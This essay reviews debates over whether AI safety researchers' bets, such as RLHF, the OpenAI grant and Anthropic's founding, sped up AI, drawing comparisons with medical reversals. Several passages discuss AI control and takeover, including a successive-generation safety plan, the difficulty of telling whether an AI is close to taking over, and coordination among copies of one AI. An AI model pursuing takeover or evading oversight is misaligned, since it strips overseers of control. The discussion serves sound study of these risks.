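DeepMind's leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned by acting in simulated worlds. By around 2018, Shane Legg had set up a technical safety team and a secretive AGI team, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team". The AGI team spent some time on Gaia, a huge virtual world where it hoped to repeat part of human evolution by having agents hunt and eat one another. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind then, doesn't think anything came of it. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

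Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance", according to Mallaby. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he told them they had better catch up. Hassabis thought that language had limited value without experience of the physical world. Irving replied that people have such experience and their language already contains what they learned from it, an argument he had first written up at OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the work on Sparrow.

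This is good evidence that a safety researcher sped up DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals. It's harder to say by how much, because OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020 and DeepMind could hardly have ignored it.

People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo suspects that this argument was insincere, because researchers at all three companies later added reinforcement learning to their language models. That inference seems hasty, since someone could reasonably think that applying a little reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from human writing is much less dangerous than training an agent from scratch on rewards alone.

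A comment on *What just happened?* describes a benefit that Ngo left out. The commenter, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, recalls that the company then advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. It took months of internal lobbying before staff could acknowledge the risk more freely. The commenter credits Irving, among others, with helping to change the atmosphere. Irving may therefore have made the danger easier to discuss at DeepMind as well as bringing the company into the language-model race.

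### Anthropic builds an assistant in order to align it

Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described a general-purpose assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper said that researchers had once had a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, since no highly capable general AI existed to study, but that large language models had removed this excuse. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer, and this assistant was the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's main product.

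RLHF was supposed to lead to debate, amplification and similar methods, and Ngo's larger complaint is that, roughly speaking, this next step never came. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI, first with constitutional AI and then with AI-written tests and AI-assisted searches for bad behaviour.

The company has recently put a lot of effort into automating alignment research. Ngo thinks this automation will speed up AI more than its supporters expect, because a model that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too. Ngo suggests that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models along the way.

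### What "pessimization" means, and compared with what

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal, which for the AI safety community was differential progress. Ngo still isn't confident that faster AI was bad for the world, so the criticism is about conduct. It applies both to people who do this and to any community that doesn't hold them to account.

In a discussion below the post, Ngo sorted research by how directly it addresses alignment. Type 1 research works on the hard parts of alignment, type 2 aims to make more type 1 research possible, and type 3 does the same for type 2. On this simplified account, Christiano's early theory was type 1 and his work on RLHF was type 2. Amodei's scaling was type 3, since it would provide better models for research like Christiano's. People came to see type 2 and then type 3 work as typical alignment research. If each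 step had a 50% chance of success, type 3 work would lead to progress on the hard parts of alignment one time in eight, whereas a bigger model is more capable as soon as someone trains it.

One reader thought "pessimization" was the wrong word because it implies that a group made its goal harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Ngo's examples mostly show that the group did worse than if it had worked only on safety. By that standard, effective altruists have pessimized animal welfare simply because some of them work on other things.

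| Scenario | AI reaches a dangerous level | Researcher-years of alignment work by then |
|---|---|---|
| The community never exists | 2034 | 100 |
| It does both safety and capabilities work | 2030 | 500 |
| It does only safety work | 2033 | 1,500 |

Here the community's mixed strategy, shown in the second row, leaves the world with five times as much alignment work as there would have been without the community, but only a third as much as the community could have achieved. The strategy is a success by the first comparison and a serious mistake by the second. Another reader defended the stricter second comparison because staying out of capabilities work was an obvious option at the time. That reader argued that most of Anthropic's staff could have been doing alignment research, instead of roughly 90% of them working on capabilities.

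The verdict also depends on who belongs to the community, which will look responsible for a great deal if everyone who was once close to it counts as a member. One of Ngo's examples is Situational Awareness, an investment firm that put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team. The researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning group didn't regard the people at the firm as safety people, and another reader thought it unfair to blame people who wanted to avoid a race for what an open advocate of racing did. Ngo replied that Aschenbrenner had been firmly in the safety camp at OpenAI. Someone else pointed out that the firm's research director, Carl Shulman, had worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2010 to 2013.

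### The benefits nobody counted

Sam Marks of Anthropic restated Ngo's case as an argument about his own career: he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, so if their policy made things worse, he should change his. Marks accepted both points and said he wouldn't argue that this time would be different. He also agreed that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more valuable and brought in investment, but he thought Ngo had simply assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

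Marks described several ways in which AI could be worse than it is. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly refrain. They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also of some use on tasks that no program can score, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved, whereas they could have been very good at making money and useless for that work. Marks thinks building AI from language models probably helped with all of this, in which case Amodei and Irving deserve some credit as well as blame.

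He also considered the commercial side effects unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, so almost any progress on alignment will improve the products. A critic used the same connection as an objection, arguing that if a company can't release a model until it behaves well, whoever makes it do so removes one of the main obstacles to building the next one.

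Another reply to Marks argued that companies will eventually fix any fault that hurts sales, with or without the safety community. On this view, fixing it early gains no extra time for the harder problems that nobody has a commercial reason to solve, and may leave less. The weak point, as another reader noticed, is that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to want it fixed without being obvious enough to make the whole world stop and wait for a solution.

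A co-author of *Safetywashing*, a study of tests used to measure AI safety, reported in the same discussion that scores on about half of these tests correlated closely with general capabilities. That half included tests of how well a model matches human preferences. The result supports Ngo's view that a lot of work called safety research measures or improves AI's general capabilities. It also counts against giving up the distinction between safety and capabilities research, because the other half of the tests did measure something else. The co-author recommended that researchers report the correlation for their own tests instead of arguing about relevance.

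Ngo agreed with Marks that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. Ngo declined to weigh the harms against the benefits because that would require counterfactuals nobody can judge reliably. This leaves a gap in Ngo's case, because the people Ngo criticizes mostly accept that speeding up AI is bad in itself and say that other effects outweigh it. As one reader argued, showing that they were wrong requires some idea of how large each effect was.

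Ngo answered by looking at how people had reasoned. Their arguments relied on counterfactuals that they often didn't spell out, and didn't seem to change after ChatGPT's release, which should have been a shock. That is fair evidence that they reasoned poorly, but it doesn't show that the bet turned out badly.

Ngo did change his mind a little on learning from the discussion that Yudkowsky, no enthusiast for OpenAI, had praised its 2020 paper on summaries when it came out. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realized their reward model would break down if optimized against too hard, and had then measured how much optimization it could withstand. Ngo called this surprising and said it made RLHF look somewhat more like a reasonable bet that had gone wrong, and less like a predictable mistake.

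### Can each AI help to make the next one safe?

Marks wanted Ngo to directly address the plan behind much of this work, which is to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. In Marks's account, each generation must avoid taking over and be honest and capable enough to help ensure the same of its successor. If each generation has an independent 95% chance of meeting these conditions, the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising each generation's chance to 97% raises the chance for all ten to about 74%, which is why Marks cares so much about small improvements.

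Ngo objected that nobody can tell whether the figure is 95% or 50%. An AI that could nearly take over looks much like one that is nowhere near it, so a company can believe the plan is working until it fails. Ngo compared the situation to British rule in India, where a small number of officials kept control only as long as the people they governed stayed divided. Copies of a single AI might coordinate much more easily.

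They also tried an analogy with the First World War. Ngo imagined people in 1905 who foresaw the war, worked on more accurate weapons in the hope of sparing civilians, and attracted a wave of investment in weapons. Marks thought he might be more like a medic. He also offered a comparison he admitted was more contentious, to an engineer who improves targeting to reduce civilian deaths, knowing this will also make the army more effective. Ngo liked the engineer comparison and thought it fitted.

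### Was there a better strategy to be had?

The simplest alternative to Ngo's explanation is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, whatever strategy people chose. Researchers know how to make a model better at a task they can measure, but in 2017 nobody knew what a solution to alignment would look like. This explains well why alignment research achieved less than people hoped, but less well why safety researchers led so much of the capabilities work.

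Others doubted that the community had sped up AI much. One critic of Ngo thought that companies with no connection to the community had been increasing their computing power since 2012 and would have found the same methods. The critic gave two to four years as an upper limit on the total speed-up. That is far more than the days and weeks in the 2023 dispute, but it covers everything the community did. Ngo partly agrees that this progress was inevitable. Hao has argued that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build enormous language models, but Ngo thinks Hao gives too little weight to the steadily falling cost of computing.

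Ngo's opening post describes an early community that thought clearly and later went wrong by courting prestige. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, replied that the early thinkers were also bad at strategy. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for a small team, perhaps with just one philosopher, to build a self-improving AI. Ngo wishes Open Philanthropy had given the institute more money in 2016, but Dai thought the money would have gone towards this plan. In his view, people are generally very bad at strategy and philosophy, so there may have been no sound approach to return to.

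Ngo asked for evidence that the institute still held the plan in 2016. Dai couldn't remember the institute withdrawing it before then, and a former employee had told him that the institute was recruiting for a serious attempt at AGI. Ngo's better reply was that the plan failed safely, because its first step was theory, and when the theory proved too hard, the institute had not built anything dangerous. OpenAI's approach began with building larger models, so it affected the world whether or not the alignment research succeeded. Comparing two bets by what happens if they fail is useful when nobody knows which is right, and it doesn't require the people making them to be good strategists.

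### Anthropic as a correction and a new bet

Around the end of 2020, Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and founded Anthropic. They left within months of GPT-3's release and almost three years before OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman. Their withdrawal of support for OpenAI was one of the fastest corrections of an early AI safety bet.

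However, Anthropic's founders don't seem to have changed their minds about building large language models. They kept scaling them at the new company, which needed its own customers and investors. Ngo calls this a blind spot, because Amodei's work at OpenAI helped create the race that he now cites as a reason for Anthropic to stay at the front.

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was in 2022, when, according to Amodei, it had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it, for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. One reader, who wanted someone with less at stake to confirm Amodei's account, thought the decision might be among the most consequential in the history of AI safety but wasn't sure it was a good one. The reader reasoned that if Anthropic had gone first, their grandmother might now be using Claude, and Anthropic would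 have more influence over the public and politicians. Another reader would have preferred that outcome. Anthropic's supporters may therefore disagree about the decision, depending on whether they value its caution or its ability to win.

Anthropic's defenders have other evidence. Ngo praises the early work of Chris Olah's team there on how neural networks operate internally, and counts the company's stand against the Trump administration among the few cases of anyone in the field standing up to power. One commenter argued that even a lab that didn't want to race commercially would have to match the leading models for its safety work to affect them.

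The main argument against Anthropic is that its purpose has drifted. Ngo writes that Amodei originally intended the company not to advance the frontier but never said so publicly, so nobody could hold him to it when Anthropic began advancing it. A reader sympathetic to Ngo thought the defence of Anthropic had also changed, from the claim that it advances alignment faster than capabilities to the claim that its future good behaviour will make up for the harm so far.

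To agree on whether founding Anthropic was a good bet, the two sides would have to agree on how much safer it would be than its rivals if it led, how likely it is to lead, and how much risk it adds by speeding up the race. Nobody has measured these, but invented numbers show how they combine. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary company leads when AI becomes dangerous and 10% if Anthropic does, and that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of leading. Its existence then lowers the risk by a third of ten percentage points, or about 3.3 points. Founding it was a good bet only if the extra competition adds less risk than that, whoever leads. A supporter therefore has to believe both that Anthropic would be much safer than its rivals in the final stage and that the race would have been nearly as fast without it.

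### Leaving and staying in autumn 2026

In August, *What just happened?* noted that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier. The next month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon made a broader complaint than Ngo, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that public attention to the danger had surged. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought current models posed little risk but put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

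By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI said that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

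Some of the arguments for leaving come from people inside the companies. Marks, writing before the resignations, thought that people who want to improve the world are very unlikely to do the most good by speeding up their preferred AI developer. He recommended working at outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, government institutes, or safety teams at the companies. He also doubted the old idea that safety-minded people should take ordinary jobs at a laboratory to gain influence. Anthropic already employs many such people, so one more adds little, and all staff will have less influence as AI does more of the research. Marks had found Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments, but admitted that if they had fooled him, they would probably fool a newcomer.

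His case for staying applies mainly to safety researchers, who learn which methods work on real products, catch simple faults that outsiders would miss, and can put new safeguards into use quickly. Another commenter worried that if everyone who is afraid of AI quits, only people who aren't afraid will be left to build it. This commenter thought that success in alignment would depend heavily on how careful the builders were. Ngo objects that "I care about the risk" is easy to say, and that the community has often accepted it as proof that the concern guides a person's decisions.

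Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague had kept its ideas for improving language models to itself, pointed out a problem with Ngo's examples. Ngo admires Daniel Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI, but by Ngo's standards, an even wiser Kokotajlo would never have joined. If he hadn't, hardly anyone would have listened to him. The same is probably true of Coxon and Robinson, whose warnings got attention because of where they had worked.

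Taking a job with this in mind would be risky, since few people can predict whether they will still be willing to leave after several years of good pay and friendly colleagues. Ngo thinks most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at dealing with manipulation while there. Researchers can also stay and criticize their employer in public. Ngo names Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as one of the few who do this better than Ngo or Christiano did.

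The community had not settled the matter by the autumn. On 9 September, LessWrong users were discussing a post called *Dear God, Please Do Not Resign In Protest*. The next day they were discussing someone's personal statement on joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which Karnofsky had joined nine years earlier.

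## How long correction took, and what slowed it

The new director was Paul Christiano, the leading developer of RLHF. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophically losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He hoped to help as a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee, and said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

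Christiano has become more alarmed about the near future but has not said that his earlier work was a mistake. People can change their minds about the danger, an old bet and what to do next at different times, so it is hard to say how quickly the community corrects itself.

### The five dates for each bet

| | Outreach to founders and investors | Grant to OpenAI | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 2010, when Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel | March 2017 | June 2017, first paper |
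| First known public objection | 2021, after 11 years | To OpenAI: December 2015, 15 months before the grant. To the grant: spring 2017, within weeks | January 2023 at the latest, after 5 years 7 months; possibly 2021 or 2022 |
| Acknowledgement that the bet may have done net harm | Disputed. Some readers say Yudkowsky admitted it, but one remembered this only vaguely | None known. Karnofsky calls OpenAI's effect debatable but defends the grant | None by Christiano, who accepts a speed-up of perhaps a few days and stands by the work |
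| Change of conduct by those who made the bet | Doubtful. Yudkowsky began appealing to the public in 2022–23, after 12 to 13 years, and gave other reasons | No known correction. The grant ended in 2020 without explanation, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021 over a conflict of interest | Mostly none. Irving later moved to government, partly out of unease about speeding up AI |
| End of effect | Continuing | Funding over by 2020; effect of the endorsement unknown | Continuing |

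Counting the outreach from its beginnings in 2000 would add ten years to its lags.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cut back its outreach and stopped running the Singularity Summit before 2015, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It did so to concentrate on research, not because it had reassessed the value of outreach. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) still described well-targeted outreach as potentially very valuable.

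Averaging these lags would be meaningless because the first objection came 15 months before the bet in one case and 11 years after it in another. Nobody chiefly responsible for a bet has clearly said in public that it may have done more harm than good. They may be right to stand by their bets, in which case they had no such harm to acknowledge.

The clearest changes in behavior came from other people. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left about five years after OpenAI's launch, the board dismissed Altman after almost eight, and 80,000 Hours restricted its job listings after nearly eight and a half. Some changes look quick when measured from the most recent shock instead. 80,000 Hours acted six months after the board crisis, and Habryka announced the closure of the Lightcone office eight weeks after ChatGPT came out.

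### Was the evidence too ambiguous?

People who made these bets can reasonably say that for years nobody knew how they would turn out. This explanation fits RLHF best. The early experiments involved Atari games and a simulated robot doing backflips, and the public argument didn't really begin until after ChatGPT. But OpenAI had already reported in early 2022 that this kind of training helped its customers more than a much larger model did. ChatGPT didn't settle the argument either. Christiano and Habryka agreed that it was a sensation but disagreed about how much of its success was due to RLHF.

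Open Philanthropy knew Scott Alexander's objection before it committed the money, so ambiguity is a poor excuse for the grant. The grant's effect, however, remained unclear. In a comment under *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, Moskovitz wrote that it is generally hard to tell what difference someone made on a board. Later news about OpenAI, good or bad, was therefore little evidence of whether Karnofsky's seat had been worth having.

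OpenAI's launch in 2015 showed that people who took AI risk seriously might respond by starting another laboratory. Critics attacked the founders' plan within days, but the first known public objection to the outreach that had helped alarm the founders about AI risk came six years later.

### Reviews that nobody had to finish

Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review of the grant for 2020, but nobody outside the organization could make it publish one. The review might also have been favorable. Open Philanthropy meant to ask, among other things, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, judged partly by its "likelihood of making progress toward transformative AI". In 2020, the year of GPT-3, it clearly was, so a reviewer could have counted as a success the same progress that critics regard as the harm.

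Open Philanthropy was also glad not to be OpenAI's main funder. It explained in a footnote that people may hold a dominant funder more responsible for a grantee's actions than the funder would like. This concern is understandable, but providing a smaller share of the budget gave Open Philanthropy less leverage if a review had gone badly.

Other cases suggest that a binding review is neither necessary nor enough for correction. 80,000 Hours revised its advice although nobody could force it to. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss the chief executive and did so, but had to take him back in less than a week.

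Christiano's committee has more formal power over safety than anyone has attributed to Karnofsky. An agreement with California's attorney general, quoted in the discussion of Christiano's appointment, lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". One reader warned that OpenAI could ignore its own governance rules. Nobody will know how effective this power is until the committee tries to stop a release that OpenAI badly wants.

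### Money, friendship and the price of speaking

OpenAI's old exit agreements imposed a lifetime ban on criticizing the company, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in a passage reproduced by Willison. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only seven people who had publicly said that the terms didn't apply to them.

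Christiano did sign the standard agreement. He confirmed this in September 2026, more than five years after he left OpenAI, when a reader asked him about it. He said he had never addressed it publicly and no longer had any OpenAI equity by the time he joined the US government. The agreement evidently didn't stop all his criticism of OpenAI, because in January 2023 he wrote that it was reasonable to see ChatGPT's release as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". One reader had worried that his silence about the agreement made him less likely to blow the whistle as a director, but found his explanation fairly reasonable.

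The exit agreements help explain why former OpenAI staff said so little, but not why people who had never worked there also held back. While writing *What just happened?*, Ngo reread a LessWrong post that had questioned OpenAI's effect on risk and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that the community would alienate OpenAI. He also admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he later took a job there.

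Jan Kulveit suggested in the comments on *What just happened?* that people's beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, so nobody has to decide to do harm for money. He thought intelligence didn't protect them, because clever people produce better justifications. Another commenter dismissed this, saying he thought he could earn ten times his current income by working on capabilities but cared much more about staying alive.

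The grant is the obvious case where friendship might have slowed correction, since Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI's researchers. Outsiders can't tell how much these ties affected his judgement. In the RLHF dispute, by contrast, Habryka publicly criticized the work of one of the community's most respected researchers, who answered him in detail, and they eventually agreed on much of the arithmetic. The founders of Anthropic also gave up secure positions at OpenAI, though starting a company gave them new money and status to protect.

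Readers of Christiano's announcement argued about whether people must speak less freely in public to gain access to powerful institutions. One thought it a decent arrangement for some thoughtful people to join and speak less freely while others stay independent. Another found it crazy that people have to choose, and that everyone accepts this. The arrangement also leaves independent critics guessing about what happens inside the institutions. Ngo protested the appointment by giving up his membership of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where Christiano's ideas are influential. He said ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, himself and Christiano included, to behave with little integrity.

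### "Someone else would do it"

Suppose three teams each have an independent 70% chance of developing a new method if they try. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If any one team stayed out, the chance would still be 91%, so each team can correctly say that it adds only about six percentage points. But if all three stayed out, the chance that any of them develops the method would be zero.

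Ngo sees this pattern in the launch of ChatGPT. The people most likely to release something similar were also safety-minded researchers, who told themselves that someone else would do it anyway. The development of RLHF at the three leading laboratories also fits the pattern, as does Altman's case for founding OpenAI, which began from the premise that nobody could stop AI development.

Open Philanthropy originally made almost the opposite argument for the grant, that its own involvement would make a difference. Karnofsky only later compared OpenAI with whatever company might have replaced it. Such reasoning is sometimes correct. For example, the large companies that bid for Geoffrey Hinton's work in 2012 would have pursued AI anyway.

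This belief can delay correction for a long time because it is hard to disprove. It looks right if a rival builds the same thing, and if no rival does, that may be because the first team removed the need by publishing its work.

### Restraint before the harm was visible

Some people withheld research before anyone could point to damage. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means for an AI system to reason about the real world, and they couldn't predict where the answers would lead.

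They compared their discoveries to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the possible error in a calculation, which makes results more trustworthy but doesn't speed up computers. If their discoveries were like that, they should publish everything. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat on its own, but it was central to inventing systems that can. If their discoveries were like that, publishing might eventually speed up AI, perhaps after five or ten years.

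MIRI expected secrecy to have other benefits. Its researchers had found that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to worry about the consequences of each idea. MIRI also expected them to save time by not writing for outsiders. It accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with like-minded people elsewhere, and considered this a real drawback.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the research had made less concrete progress than expected, and MIRI began scaling it back. The institute spent a little over $7.4 million that year, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). In 2023, it started moving into communications and governance. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI withheld anything dangerous, or whether open discussion would have exposed the problems with the research sooner.

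Anthropic's restraint was much briefer. It held Claude back in 2022 but released it in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to be first. The wait delayed the race by at most the time between Claude being ready and OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, since a company acting alone can delay a race only until a competitor releases its own model.

Kulveit argues that people get little credit for steps they don't take. His main example is his group in Prague, which had kept quiet about ways to improve language models. One commenter estimated that the group had received about $2 million in total. Its funding improved in 2026, but Kulveit didn't think that changed the argument. MIRI, by contrast, reported strong support in 2020, including a new award of $563,000. It already had a reputation and loyal donors before it stopped publishing, while a small new group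 that withholds its best ideas has little else to show a funder.

Readers looked for ways to reward researchers for withholding ideas. One suggested that researchers publish a hash of each withheld idea, a short code computed from the text, so they could later prove they had written it. Another had considered this but thought that showing the idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third pointed out that "anyone can claim to have not done stuff" and preferred to count harm against those who cause it.

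The lack of credit also distorts what people learn from the past. Sam Marks of Anthropic noted that the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it, so retrospectives tend to favour action. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* similarly argues that technologies nobody deployed are hard to study, so people probably underestimate how often societies have held back.

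### How long medicine takes

Medicine is a rough comparison, because doctors often adopt treatments on incomplete evidence and researchers test them later. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for medical reversals, where a randomized trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or simpler alternative. They found 396 among 3,017 trials (13%), but many of those trials tested new treatments. Of the 1,644 that tested an established practice, 24% led to a reversal. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a count from a single journal between 2001 and 2010 that put the figure at 40%.

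Three of the examples described by Herrera-Perez and colleagues have dates that allow a comparison:

- US regulators cleared a mechanical chest-compression device for sale in 2002. The contradicting trial came out in 2006, after four years.
- Compression stockings became widely used after 2000, and stroke guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots. In 2009, after nine years, a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients found no fewer clots with thigh-length stockings and more adverse events (5% against 1%).
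- US regulators approved an implant for inflammation inside the eye in 2005. In 2017, after twelve years, a trial found that patients with the implant had worse sight than those on ordinary drugs. The difference had taken seven years of follow-up to establish.

These lags run from adoption to a decisive test. None of the AI bets has had such a test, though the outreach is sixteen years old and the other two are more than nine. The eleven years before someone objected to the outreach are not comparable to the nine years before the stockings trial, because an objection is much weaker evidence than a trial.

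A decisive test doesn't always end support for a practice, either. A 2003 analysis, described in *Oxidative Stress and Inflammation in Heart Disease*, pooled large trials of two supplements that many people hoped would protect the heart. Vitamin E made no difference among more than 77,000 people, and beta-carotene was associated with worse outcomes among more than 131,000. In 2013, *Dietary Intake of Carotenoids and Their Antioxidant and Anti-Inflammatory Effects* still called the evidence for beta-carotene and related compounds promising "despite the contradictions", and suggested that the synthetic versions used in trials might differ from the natural ones. Companies were also enthusiastic about selling antioxidants. *More than Just Antioxidants* reports that after 2005 the number of products grew much faster than the number of scientific articles.

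The safety community may do no worse than this, but the comparison has serious limits. Medical researchers can give a treatment to half of a large group and compare the results, but nobody can rerun the 2010s without OpenAI. Many reversed treatments were useless rather than harmful, and they usually stop affecting future patients once doctors stop prescribing them. The two fields are more alike in why people act without proof. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* suggests that cancer patients and their doctors may accept untested treatments because the disease is frightening and the alternatives are poor. Many of the people behind the AI bets were similarly afraid of the future and saw only poor alternatives.

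Medicine also has more people who can find out that a treatment failed without hurting their own interests. Of the studies behind the 396 reversals, 64% had no industry funding and only 9% had industry funding alone. This doesn't prove that companies avoid unwelcome tests, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues didn't give the same breakdown for trials that supported existing practice. In AI safety, the people best placed to review the bets have mostly been those who made them, or their friends and critics.

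### Why the record makes warnings look clearer than they were

These three bets are famous because people argue about them. Nobody has a list of every commitment the community made between 2000 and 2022, so there is no equivalent of medicine's 1,644 retested practices. The three cases can show what may slow correction, but not how often the community's bets go wrong.

Looking back only at harmful bets can also make the warnings against them seem more informative than they were. As an invented example, suppose a community makes 100 bets, of which 20 are harmful. Within a year, critics publicly object to 18 of the harmful bets, but also to 48 of the 80 good ones. Someone who later studies only the harmful bets will find early warnings for 90% of them and conclude that people ignored obvious danger. At the time, though, only 18 of the 66 bets that drew objections were harmful. An objection would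 have raised the chance that a bet was harmful from 20% to 27%, which is hardly enough to justify cancelling it. Anyone who says the community should have listened to its critics needs some idea of how often they objected to good bets.

Even critics who now look right were often wrong about important details. Hoffman thought OpenAI would probably be a distraction with little bearing on superintelligence. Alexander assumed in his argument that AI might go from unimpressive to superhuman in about a month. Ngo, who is very critical of Christiano's strategy, says events have vindicated Christiano's forecast of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally expected. A funder in 2017 who wanted to follow whoever had the best judgement might well have chosen Christiano.

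RLHF's commercial success also looks more predictable in hindsight than it was. Hassabis expected the method to fail, though he had every reason to want a good chatbot. Apart from Habryka's October 2022 list, most of the private warnings are known only from what people recalled after they knew the outcome.

The people who explained their reasoning also look worst in the surviving record. Ngo could trace Christiano's reasoning in detail because Christiano had published so much of it, and Ngo thanks him for that. By Ngo's account, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, have written almost nothing comparable about their own influence on the field, so critics have far more of Christiano's mistakes to quote.
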